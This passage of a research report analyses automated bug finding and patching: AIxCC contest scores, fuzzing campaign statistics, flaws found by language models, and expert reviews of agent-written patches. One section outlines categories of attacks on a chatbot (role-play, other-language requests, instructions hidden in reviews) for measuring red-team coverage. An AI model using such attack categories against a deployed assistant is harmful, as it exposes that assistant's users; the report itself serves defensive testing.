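| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 16.3 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 0.1 |
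| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

The figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the penalty has already been subtracted from the first four columns of points. Without the penalty, Theori would have scored 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0, so Theori would have come second and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million.

Team Atlanta illustrates the penalty by applying it to each team's overall accuracy. Theori's accuracy of 44.4% would give a multiplier of 0.904, compared with 0.9999 for Team Atlanta. But the rule applied to each challenge separately, and most of Theori's errors came in bursts on a few challenges, so its actual loss was about 7% rather than nearly 10%.

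Theori may have lost second place because of duplicate patches rather than patches for flaws its system had not proved. Zhang and colleagues think a likelier cause of the bursts is that the system generated patches in parallel without filtering out duplicates well enough. If so, submitting patches for unproved flaws may have gained Theori at least as many points as it lost. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches of this kind, which could have been worth up to 18 points even before bundles, slightly more than Theori's whole penalty. Theori was one of three teams whose systems submitted such patches. Team Atlanta's system could have done the same, but the team decided against it after internal tests.

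Report assessments contributed few points, but they give some idea of how well a language model can judge a flaw without a crash to check against. Eight of the 13 warnings were real, so answering "real" every time would have got eight right. The two best-scoring teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgment, 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish, got ten and nine right. Thirteen cases are too few to rank the systems, but they give little reason to trust a language model's judgment of a flaw that nobody has reproduced.

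### How many flaws?

The systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70, which would mean they found 77% and patched 61%. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the number to 63, which raises those shares to 86% and 68%.

According to the note, the competition administrator lowered the count after a review, but no reason is given. One possible reason is that two planted flaws may have turned out to be the same one, since under the scoring guide the organizers settled the list of flaws partly from the results of the round. The 68% of flaws patched is mistakenly described in the announcement as a share "of the vulnerabilities identified". Teams patched 80% of the flaws they identified and 68% of all those planted.

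The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these on the day of the results, six in C projects and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues list 25, ten in C and 15 in Java. Neither source explains the difference. The longer list includes four integer overflows in C code, where a calculation produces a number too large to store. Leaving those out gives DARPA's six, but this may be a coincidence. Most of the Java entries are crashes in a single library for reading PDF files, and several are of the same kind, so the Java total depends on whether similar crashes are counted as one flaw. Both totals support the more important claim that every team found at least one real flaw.

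DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000 on computing and language models, and about $152 per successful task, where a task is a proof, a patch, a report assessment or a bundle. Dividing one by the other gives about 2,360 successes, more than the seven teams could have achieved even if each had handled every planted flaw and every warning once, so the count probably includes duplicates. (Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw.) The $152 is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. Spending per distinct planted flaw found was about $6,600, though a single system might find them for less, since that figure includes the cost of seven systems finding many of the same flaws.

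### What ordinary fuzzing would have found

To learn how hard the flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran many parallel copies of a fuzzer on them after the contest, without a language model. They ran the experiment three times, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per harness. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java programs expected more structured input, such as valid XML, and their projects supplied poorer sample inputs. Many of the Java flaws also caused a program to hang or run out of memory rather than crash at once.

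The fuzzer had an advantage over the contestants because the researchers pointed it only at harnesses known to lead to a flaw. A contestant facing Wireshark had 47 harnesses to choose from. So the experiment shows what fuzzing could find under good conditions, not what a fuzzing-only entrant would have scored.

The contestants found 22 flaws the fuzzer missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen were in delta challenges, where the changed code showed roughly where to look. Others required input that random alteration rarely produces: compressed data, text matching a specific pattern, or a spreadsheet that had to be valid before the program would read the dangerous part. A language model can read the code that checks the input and write input that passes the check.

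The language models probably made the difference, though the evidence is indirect. Trail of Bits, Theori and the Fuzzing Brain team used little more than basic fuzzing and language models, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing missed. Two teams added a conventional method for steering a fuzzer toward changed code, but in the delta challenges neither found a flaw that teams without the method had missed.

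If contestants found 54 flaws, including 22 that the fuzzer missed, then between them they found 32 of the fuzzer's 34 and missed two. Neither the contestants nor the fuzzer found the other seven. Two of these seven required the input to pass through several cryptographic or encoding steps, and language models made errors that accumulated across the steps. In one Java harness, a fuzzer kept running into the same shallow hang and never reached the flaws behind it. No system tried repairing the first flaw to search past it.

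Collectively missing two easy flaws sounds excellent, but it hides how many each system missed on its own. Some of the causes were mundane:

- Five flaws in one C function differed only by line number. Many systems' duplicate filters grouped crashes by function, so they treated the five as one.
- One flaw crashed the program only the second time it ran. Systems that tested each input once threw away valid proofs, whereas the organizers ran each input 100 times.
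- One flaw was visible only to a sanitizer for arithmetic errors. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.
- The PDF library brought its own version of a fuzzing tool, which overwrote the one some systems had installed.

Zhang and colleagues estimate from laboratory runs that a system that reliably applied ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three, though it would also have needed to schedule its work and avoid duplicates. But the organizers deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find, to test patching and the handling of duplicates, so the contest was not meant to measure only how well machines find difficult bugs.

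### Full disks and a missing patch

The scores suggest that teams' scoring strategies were not the main factor in the final. Theori lost 16 points for inaccuracy, while Team Atlanta finished 173 points ahead of second place. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to whose systems kept running. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) had predicted the day before the results that each team's grasp of the scoring would probably matter most, and Team Atlanta calls its own conservative strategy decisive.

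The organizers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits' score flattened after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. Wireshark, released in the third phase, was probably the cause. Building it for testing took about a terabyte of disk space, which could crash a system that did not manage its disks carefully. Theori's system also apparently did not clean up after finished challenges, since its logs from the third phase include language-model activity on projects from the first.

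Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory, and the system never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug earned more points for proofs than anyone except Team Atlanta, but lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted patches. Shellphish set its language-model budget incorrectly. Even the winner failed silently on every challenge from one Java project.

Team Atlanta found a serious bug in its system before the contest began. The system was supposed to leave harnesses alone when writing patches, and identified them by looking for "fuzz" in the file path. A few hours after submitting its final version, the team noticed in a test that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project, which would have kept the system from patching anything. The team fixed the line with hours to spare, and later discovered that no project in the final had such a name. It attributes its general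 reliability to building several bug-finding systems with different designs, so that one could fail without stopping the others.

It is hard to learn from the ranking which techniques work, because a system that missed a flaw may have lacked the ability to find it, been down, or spent its time elsewhere. The logs are rarely enough to tell which. Teams chose what data to upload, and the organizers designed the collection for live monitoring and scoring, not for explaining failures months later. Teams that spent more on language models generally scored higher (Team Atlanta spent $29,400 and Lacrosse $600), but a crashed system stops both spending and scoring, so the correlation would appear even if the extra spending achieved nothing. A better test would run the same system twice on the same challenges, with and without one component.

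### Language-model agents against each other

AIxCC could not show how such systems perform against an opponent that fights back. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested this on a small scale, with 23 attack-defense matches on the training platform Hack The Box. Both sides used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They had identical machines, and each ran two agents at once, one to attack the opponent's machine and one to defend its own. In each 15-minute match, a side could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its services available.

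Twelve matches were draws, most often because neither side captured anything and both kept their services running. Successful attacks decided only one of the 11 decisive matches. The paper attributes three to captured flags, but in two of those both sides had captured the same kind of flag, and availability broke the tie. In another decisive match, neither side found a flaw, patched anything or broke in, and one team won 40–0 on availability.

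As in 2016, an idle machine would have compared well with the real competitors. A team that did nothing and kept perfect availability would have scored 200 points in each match. The 46 real scores averaged 177, with 17 below 200, 24 at exactly 200 and five above. The comparison is rough, since an undefended machine might have lost more flags, and the 40–0 match raises the possibility that some services failed for reasons unrelated to the agents. Still, agents often damaged their own side. Defenders lost availability points by changing login settings and services that had nothing to do with the flaw.

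Balassone and colleagues wanted to know whether the model was better at attack or defense. Their answer depends on what counts as a successful defense:

| Outcome | Share of 46 team entries |
|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept full availability | 23.9% |
| Defender also suffered no break-in | 15.2% |

By the loosest standard, defense was significantly more successful than attack (p = 0.02). When defenders also had to keep everything running, the difference was no longer significant, and the paper describes the result as near-parity. The sample is too small to support that description, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers'. The tasks were also unequal, because a defender started with full administrator access to its machine,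 while an attacker had only an address. The strictest measure also counts a defense as successful if the opponent never found a way in, even if the patch had nothing to do with it.

The matches were also not fully autonomous, since people had to step in when agents got stuck. The platform does not publish a list of each machine's flaws, so nobody could tell what share the agents had found. The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent framework under test, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such agents defend well. Their abstract urges defenders to adopt frameworks of this kind, though they did publish the unfavorable scores.

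A second study from the company suggests that testing one pairing of model and framework establishes little. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports that models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but succeeded in only 20–40% of attack-defense scenarios, and that attack-defense performance varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on the framework and model. The models in both studies, like those in AIxCC, date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Newer models may well break in more often and damage their own services less, which would change the balance between attack and defense in ways that cannot be predicted from 23 matches with one older model.

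## Long fuzzing campaigns: what coverage measures and what it misses

The contests lasted hours or days. Fuzzing campaigns on public software have run for years, often on the same programs, so they show much more clearly how the rate of discovery changes as testing continues.

The largest is OSS-Fuzz, a service that Google has run for open-source projects since December 2016. A project's developers supply build instructions and harnesses. OSS-Fuzz then rebuilds and fuzzes the project, by default at least once a day, and automatically files a report when something crashes. After five months, Google (2017) counted 47 projects and over 1,000 bugs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) found that the service had fuzzed 1,288 projects by January 2025. The study collected 72,660 reports from the service's tracker, 56,173 of them marked as fixed.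 Many of these reports describe ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) puts the number of vulnerabilities at more than 11,000.

Brumley describes a campaign of the opposite kind, very wide and very short. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran an early version of Mayhem on 37,391 programs, every one available for the Debian operating system, for about five minutes each. They got 2.6 million crashes, which came down to 13,875 new bugs, and 250 exploits that would let an attacker run commands. The cost was 28 cents per bug, or about $3,900 in all. (Brumley also gives the total as three years of processor time, which works out at 42 minutes per program. The two figures agree if each program had about eight processor cores.)

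The bugs were probably that cheap to find because nobody had looked for them in this way before. OSS-Fuzz's records show that easy bugs run out quickly.

### Why each new bug costs more

Shirai and colleagues analyzed 1.12 million fuzzing sessions on 878 projects that had been in OSS-Fuzz for at least about a year. In 36% of the projects, the first session found a bug. The share fell to 20% in the second session and below 5% by the 26th, then settled around 2.2%. At one session a day, that is roughly one bug-finding session per project every six or seven weeks.

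The rate did not fall to zero even after two thousand sessions, probably because developers keep adding code with new bugs in it. On a program that nobody changes, the decline should continue. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, describe it with a simple model, in which a fuzzer draws inputs at random and each input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ. After n inputs, the expected number of different bugs found is

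S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

summed over all the bugs. With M machines, the fuzzer tries Mn inputs in the same time.

Suppose one machine tries a million inputs a day on a program with 20 bugs. One input in a million triggers the most common bug, one in two million the next, one in four million the one after that, and so on down the list. The formula then gives:

| Machines | Bugs found in a day, on average | Average time to hit the most common bug |
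|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 24 hours |
| 2 | 2.4 | 12 hours |
| 4 | 3.3 | 6 hours |
| 8 | 4.3 | 3 hours |
| 16 | 5.3 | 90 minutes |
| 1,024 | 11.3 | 84 seconds |

Each doubling of the number of machines adds about one bug. With 1,024 machines, a tester can rediscover in 84 seconds the bugs that one machine found in a day, but running all of them for a full day finds only about ten more bugs than running one.

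The result depends on some bugs being much harder to trigger than others. If an input had the same one-in-100-million chance of triggering each of the 20, doubling the machines would almost double the number found. Böhme and Falk's measurements fit the logarithmic pattern, which is why they think real bugs vary this much. They fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time, and in most of their experiments the number of extra discoveries grew no faster than the logarithm of the number of machines. On Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

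They simulated the 64 machines by dividing the time stamps in recorded runs, as if the fuzzer had been faster. This is a fair way to test how slowly new discoveries come, but it makes the other half of their finding true by construction, since a run with its time stamps divided by 512 will always reach the same bugs 512 times sooner. Real machines have to share what they find. In a preliminary test with 32 fuzzers running in parallel, those that didn't share their discoveries did little better than fuzzers that used no coverage feedback at all.

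Böhme and Falk draw a reassuring conclusion for defenders. In their example, Google has stopped finding bugs on 25,000 machines, so it switches to a hundred times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find five more in a month. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with only twice Google's 2.5 million machines finds even one at about 15% or less. That looks too low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, which should put the chance nearer to one half.

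In either case, the reassurance holds only against an attacker who uses the same fuzzer. Several security researchers made this point when Böhme and Falk asked for reactions, and one noted that better ways of altering inputs can reduce the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. In the model, a better fuzzer changes the probabilities, so a bug that the defender's fuzzer has a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being found by an attacker's better one.

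### Running a line is not testing it

A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, so coverage is worth measuring. But it is hard to know what full coverage would be, because some code can never run at all and some can't run from the harness in use. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, point out that no general method can decide which code a fuzzer could reach, since that would amount to solving software verification. A campaign stuck at 60% coverage may be doing badly, or it may have reached everything its harness allows.

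The coverage percentage can also change for reasons unrelated to the fuzzer. In mbedtls, an encryption library, coverage fell steadily over 2,247 measurements because developers kept adding code while the fuzzer ran about the same number of lines. Shirai and colleagues conclude that continuous fuzzing steadily increases coverage, because the median across projects rose almost without interruption as sessions accumulated (a rank correlation of 0.96). Within individual projects, though, the median correlation was almost zero (0.006). The late sessions include only projects that joined early or ran often, so part of the rise may come from changes in which projects were in the sample.

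They also compared coverage before and after each session:

| Change in line coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Stayed the same | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Fell | 27.9% | 18.4% |

Bugs clearly tend to turn up when coverage changes, but it is less clear that reaching more code reveals them. Coverage also fell more often in the sessions that found bugs, which Shirai and colleagues attribute to large changes in the code. New code changes the coverage percentage and introduces bugs, so coverage changes and bug discoveries would coincide even if the fuzzer had not improved.

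In a fifth of the sessions that found a bug, coverage didn't change. Some of these cases may be measurement artifacts, because OSS-Fuzz records coverage once a day and only 5,465 of 49,470 reports could be matched to an exact version of the code. But a fuzzer can also find a new bug in code it has already run. For example, a line that divides by a number fails only when that number is zero, but the line counts as covered after it runs once with any value.

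Even when the fuzzer reaches the bad value, the error can go unnoticed, because sanitizers detect only particular kinds of error. A memory checker, for example, won't report a wrong answer if the program calculates it without accessing forbidden memory. FuzzingBrain's list of findings, *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, includes a correctness bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

Researchers often compare fuzzers by coverage, because every run yields a coverage figure while many runs find no bugs. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found a strong correlation between coverage and bugs found. This doesn't guarantee that the fuzzer with the best coverage finds the most bugs. Longer runs increase both, which alone would create a correlation, even if one fuzzer's extra coverage consisted of harmless code for printing help messages. Böhme and Falk recommend comparing how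 long fuzzers take to find the same bugs or reach the same coverage. They warn that a small lead in coverage after a fixed time can be misleading, because a small gain late in a run may take many times the effort.

### Estimating what is left

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) uses ecology to explain what a tester can conclude from a campaign that finds nothing. An ecologist who catches insects in a rain forest never catches every species, but can learn something about the missing ones from the catch. If most species appear many times, the survey is nearly complete, but if many appear only once, there are probably plenty more to find.

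The standard version of this idea is the Good–Turing estimate, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* teaches as a way to estimate the remaining risk after a campaign that finds no bugs. The estimate is the number of pieces of code that exactly one input has reached, divided by the total number of inputs. If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and 12 branches have each been reached by exactly one of them, the next input should reach about 0.000012 new branches on average. The chance that it reaches any new branch is at most that number, and so is the chance that it triggers an undiscovered bug, if all such bugs are in unexplored code.

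Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, use an imaginary program to show how badly this can go wrong. Most inputs take a short path through the program, and a few take a path about a thousand steps long. After 99 inputs, four pieces of code have been reached exactly once, so the estimate is 4/99, or 0.04. The hundredth input takes the long path, which raises the number of pieces reached exactly once to 1,021. The estimate jumps to 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

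The remedy is to count the inputs that reached something no other input reached. Three of the first 100 did, so the estimate is 3/100. On eight real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth. With the older method, a tester who stopped once the estimated risk fell below a set limit would have wasted about seven times as much time.

So the Good–Turing estimate is too high. But Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, had found that estimates of this type are substantially too low, and that a tester might have to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reduce the risk to the estimated level. The findings are compatible because the statistics assume that inputs are drawn independently with fixed probabilities, which suits a fuzzer that generates inputs blindly. A coverage-guided fuzzer builds on its discoveries, so its chance of hitting a particular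 bug grows over time, and its past results understate what it is about to find. A tester therefore can't just apply a safety margin in one direction. Lee and Böhme's method also reduced the error for coverage-guided fuzzers, by up to a factor of ten.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects such statistics for fuzzing campaigns altogether. It objects that program outputs aren't independent, and that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. Counting branches instead of crashes avoids the second problem, since nobody disputes which branch is which. It relies on the assumption that bugs come with new coverage, however, and the sessions in which OSS-Fuzz found a bug while coverage stood still suggest that this often fails. (Fuzzers usually track branches and how often each one runs, which is finer than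 the line coverage in those records, so the true failure rate is probably lower than a fifth.)

Even a correct estimate can make a program seem safer than it is. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants the chance of finding a vulnerability to be at most one in 100 million per input. At that rate, a fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second would still hit one about once a day on average. The estimate covers only bugs that this fuzzer could reach through this harness and that its sanitizers could detect. It is the probability that the fuzzer's next random input will expose a vulnerability, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses inputs after reading the source code.

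### Flaws that outlived the fuzzers

Since 2024, language models have found several flaws in software that fuzzers had tested for years. In most cases, the finders' accounts show why the fuzzers missed the flaw.

In several cases, the harness was at fault. Google had language models write new harnesses for OSS-Fuzz projects, fix compilation errors, run the harnesses, correct obvious mistakes and sort through the resulting crashes. The new harnesses reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects. In the most extreme case, coverage of one project rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The work uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades, and Google believes no existing human-written harness could have found it.

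More hours of fuzzing would not have found that flaw, because its probability under the old harnesses was zero, and in Böhme and Falk's formula such a bug stays undiscovered however large n becomes. The estimates of remaining risk would have missed it too. FuzzingBrain reports a similar case, also in OpenSSL, where an illegal memory read went unnoticed for 25 years until somebody repaired a broken harness. By then the group had reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of them found by checking OSS-Fuzz harnesses.

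The bug Google found in cJSON, a small library for reading JSON data, raises more doubt about coverage as a measure. The new harness found it in a function that a human-written harness already fuzzed. Google explains that line coverage can't capture every path and state, and that the same code can behave differently under different settings.

A clearer example of an unreached state is a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, found the flaw, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. FFmpeg's decoder numbers the pieces of each frame and reserves one value to mean "no piece here". If a frame has tens of thousands of pieces, one of them gets the reserved value as its number, and the program writes outside its memory. Ordinary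 videos run the same lines of code but have only a handful of pieces per frame, so they don't trigger the error. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, and according to Carlini and colleagues every fuzzer and human reviewer has missed it since. A sanitizer would have detected the illegal write if a fuzzer had produced a frame with enough pieces.

The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Because a check is missing, a remote sender can supply a number far outside the expected range. The number makes a later comparison give the wrong result, so the program takes two steps that should never occur together, and the machine crashes. Normal use doesn't reach this state either. Carlini and colleagues don't mention fuzzing when they discuss this flaw, so it is better evidence of what human auditors miss than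 of what fuzzers miss.

In 2024, Big Sleep, a Google project that uses language models to search for vulnerabilities, found a memory error in the database engine SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) reports that neither OSS-Fuzz nor SQLite's own extensive tests had caught it. SQLite was among the first projects in OSS-Fuzz, which had found eight potential vulnerabilities in it by May 2017.

These are selected successes, so they don't show how often the models failed. In a broader test, Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the worst crash each model could produce from 1 to 5. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced around 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest grades and took complete control of ten fully patched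 programs. Years of fuzzing had evidently missed many bugs. But the test didn't compare the models with fuzzers given the same budget and newly written harnesses, so it can't show how much the model's reasoning contributed and how much came from testing the code again in a new way.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced a few dozen findings, or several hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The comparison with 28 cents is rough because the programs and methods were different, but it fits the idea that the bugs left in well-tested software are expensive to find.

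### What would coverage of prompts mean?

Code coverage can't measure how much of a language model a red team has tested, though such a figure would be useful. A model performs essentially the same operations on every prompt, with different numbers, so a single harmless greeting would bring line coverage close to 100%.

A developer could instead count the distinct combinations of activations that a set of prompts produces inside the model. This would resemble the finer measures that fuzzers use. But there are far too many combinations to cover, and most presumably have nothing to do with harm. The developer could not learn much about safety from this count without evidence that new combinations tend to come with new failures, comparable to the link between coverage and bugs in software.

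A more natural approach is to make a table of what an attacker might want and how they might try to get it. For the bookshop's assistant, the rows could be kinds of novel and the columns kinds of attack, such as role-play, requests in another language or instructions hidden in reviews. A tester can then see which boxes are empty and find the equivalent of a missing harness. If nobody has tested hidden instructions, running more role-play attacks won't fill that gap. Carlini and colleagues do something comparable for code when they assign each copy of the model a different file, so that hundreds of copies don't all report the same bug.

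But software is already divided into files and lines, whereas somebody has to invent the categories for prompts. An attack that nobody has thought of has no category, so a full table may still omit attacks that work on the assistant. Testing a category also doesn't rule out a weakness in it, just as the fuzzers' coverage of cJSON's function didn't rule out a bug there. One phrasing of a role-play attack may fail where another works, and because the assistant's answers vary at random, a tester would have to try even the same phrasing many times.

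The discovery rate looks more promising because it doesn't require a complete list. If a red team's last thousand successful attacks were all of kinds it had already found, there may be few left for it to find. But kinds of attack are even harder to tell apart than the causes of crashes in fuzzing. Analysts already struggle to decide whether two crashes have the same cause, and there is no agreed rule for when two jailbreaks count as the same. The judge may also misclassify failed attacks as successes, and each error can look like a new kind of attack.

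The bigger problem in self-play is that the attacker learns. A fuzzer that learns already breaks the assumption of constant odds. A self-play attacker can also become narrower, because it earns reward for attacks that work and may settle on a few of them. This mode collapse would make new kinds of attack rarer, as would a safer model. A developer could not tell the two apart from the discovery rate alone, and would need to test the model with a different attacker.

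## Faulty repairs: what manual review and retesting found

If a patched program no longer crashes on an input, the patch may have fixed the flaw or only blocked that input. As with a fuzzing campaign that finds nothing, a flaw may remain. Automatic checks usually require the patched program to compile, pass the project's existing tests and run the original proof of vulnerability without crashing. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes all three checks. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* acknowledges that a system can check whether a patch is plausible but cannot fully verify that it is correct. Someone therefore has to review plausible patches manually to find out how many are wrong.

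### Four ways to get a repair wrong

Zhang and colleagues checked patches that two coding agents wrote for AIxCC's planted flaws. Some blocked only the known exploit. In both libexif, which reads photo metadata, and systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, a memory-handling function called from several places left a pointer to memory the program had already released. The agents fixed the spot that crashed but not the function itself, so other code that calls it may still be exposed.

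Other patches hid the symptom. Several flaws in the PDF library PDFBox sent the program into an endless loop, and a common patch capped the number of times the loop could run. The program no longer hangs, but the mistake that kept the loop going is still there, and a large legitimate file might now hit the cap.

A patch can also remove or change functionality. In the proxy program Shadowsocks, one extra statement made part of the encoding code unreachable. Zhang and colleagues class this as a new bug, which is also accurate. In an archive-handling library, a patch that should only have checked where links point rewrote relative links as absolute ones, so they would break if someone moved the extracted folder.

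Finally, a patch can introduce a new bug. One flaw in systemd made the program free the same memory twice. An agent's patch removed a call that freed the memory, which caused a memory leak instead. Other agent patches for the same flaw hid the symptom or fixed only the code path that crashed.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) gives counts from a later and larger review of 145 faulty patches for the same set of flaws. Some patches had more than one fault:

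| Fault | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke what the program normally does | 55 |
| Treated the symptom | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Relied on a function or type that doesn't deserve the trust | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

Further exploits may never reveal the most common fault, because the attack really does fail. The fourth row includes the mistake behind OpenSSL's Heartbleed bug. In a Wireshark challenge, many agents kept trusting the length given in the packet.

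### Plausible patches that reviewers rejected

Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the flaws two agents could repair under good conditions. The agents were MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Each agent received a working exploit, the sanitizer's report and a list of the functions running when the program crashed, so it didn't have to find the flaw itself. Each made three runs per flaw and could write up to three patches per run. Two experts then examined the patches that passed every automatic check.

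Reviewers rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). This reversed the agents' ranking. MultiRetrieval had led by 57 to 53 on the automatic checks, but Claude Code led by 33 to 31 after the review.

The remainders, 33 and 31, match the numbers of flaws that each agent repaired correctly. The study therefore seems to count one result per flaw and to credit the agent if any of its three runs succeeded. Someone who ran an agent once and accepted the first plausible patch could get worse results than these.

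In February 2026, Team Atlanta repeated the exercise with ten combinations of newer agents and models and read all 630 resulting patches. The best combination repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, and roughly 20% of its plausible patches were wrong. The weakest repaired about 36, and roughly 40% of its plausible patches were wrong. The model affected the results more than the agent software did. Team Atlanta compares these results directly with the earlier Claude Code result, but it ran each new combination only once, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

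### Eleven accurate patches out of eleven

The contestants' accuracy in the AIxCC final varied even more. The table combines Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures with the checks each system ran before submitting a patch.

| Team | Patches counted | Accurate | Exploits replayed | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | Up to 20 per flaw | Project tests, model review, 5 minutes of fuzzing |
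| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% | All known | Project tests, model review |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% | Up to 15 per sanitizer | Project tests |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% | All known | None |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% | One | Project tests |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% | All known | Project tests |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% | Up to 5 | Project tests; for patches without a proof, also model review and 25 seconds of fuzzing |

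Shellphish's perfect score came from only eleven patches, too few to show that its system had solved patching. The contest had 63 planted flaws, and a sample of eleven gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If each patch had independently had a 75% chance of being accurate, the system would still have got all eleven right about 4% of the time.

The definition of accuracy was also generous because it ignored patches that failed only the functionality tests. A system could therefore have broken several programs in the AIxCC final and kept its 100% accuracy, whereas in 2016 teams lost points for patches that broke a service. The patches counted as accurate had passed automatic tests, but so had the laboratory patches, and experts rejected over a third of those. The contest's tests were stricter because they included exploits from every team, but they could still miss damage to a function that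 no test covered.

The low accuracy figures, by contrast, understate the quality of the patches, because duplicates counted as inaccurate. Some of the many patches that Fuzzing Brain and Theori submitted may have been good repairs that another patch had made redundant.

Shellphish's long list of checks may have contributed to its result, but the team also held patches back for at least an hour so that it could pick a small set covering all the known exploits. That alone would reduce duplicates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the teams' techniques separately, so it isn't possible to tell from the contest which check was responsible.

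### More exploits, including other people's

Testing a patch against several exploits can reveal whether it blocks only one of them. In AIxCC's semifinal, teams had to submit patches against proofs they had found themselves, but the final pooled all teams' proofs. Pooling makes it harder to fit a patch to one input, since another team may have reached the flaw by a different path. It is unclear how often this caught a bad patch, because the accuracy figures combine such failures with duplicates and patches that did not compile. Pooling also helps little if all the teams found nearly the same input.

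Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *PatchBench*. They tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ projects. They chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions running when the program crashes, so an agent could not succeed just by editing the code named in the error report. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code to stop models from reciting a published fix.

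To get more exploits, the researchers fuzzed each unpatched program in two ways, for ten minutes each. A fuzzer that followed the path of the known exploit and then branched off found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four for an ordinary fuzzer. The researchers replayed all these inputs on the patched program, then checked that it still behaved properly.

| Agent | Stops the original exploit | Stops all exploits | Also behaves correctly |
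|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Team Atlanta's AIxCC system | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Trail of Bits' AIxCC system | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| Theori's AIxCC system | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

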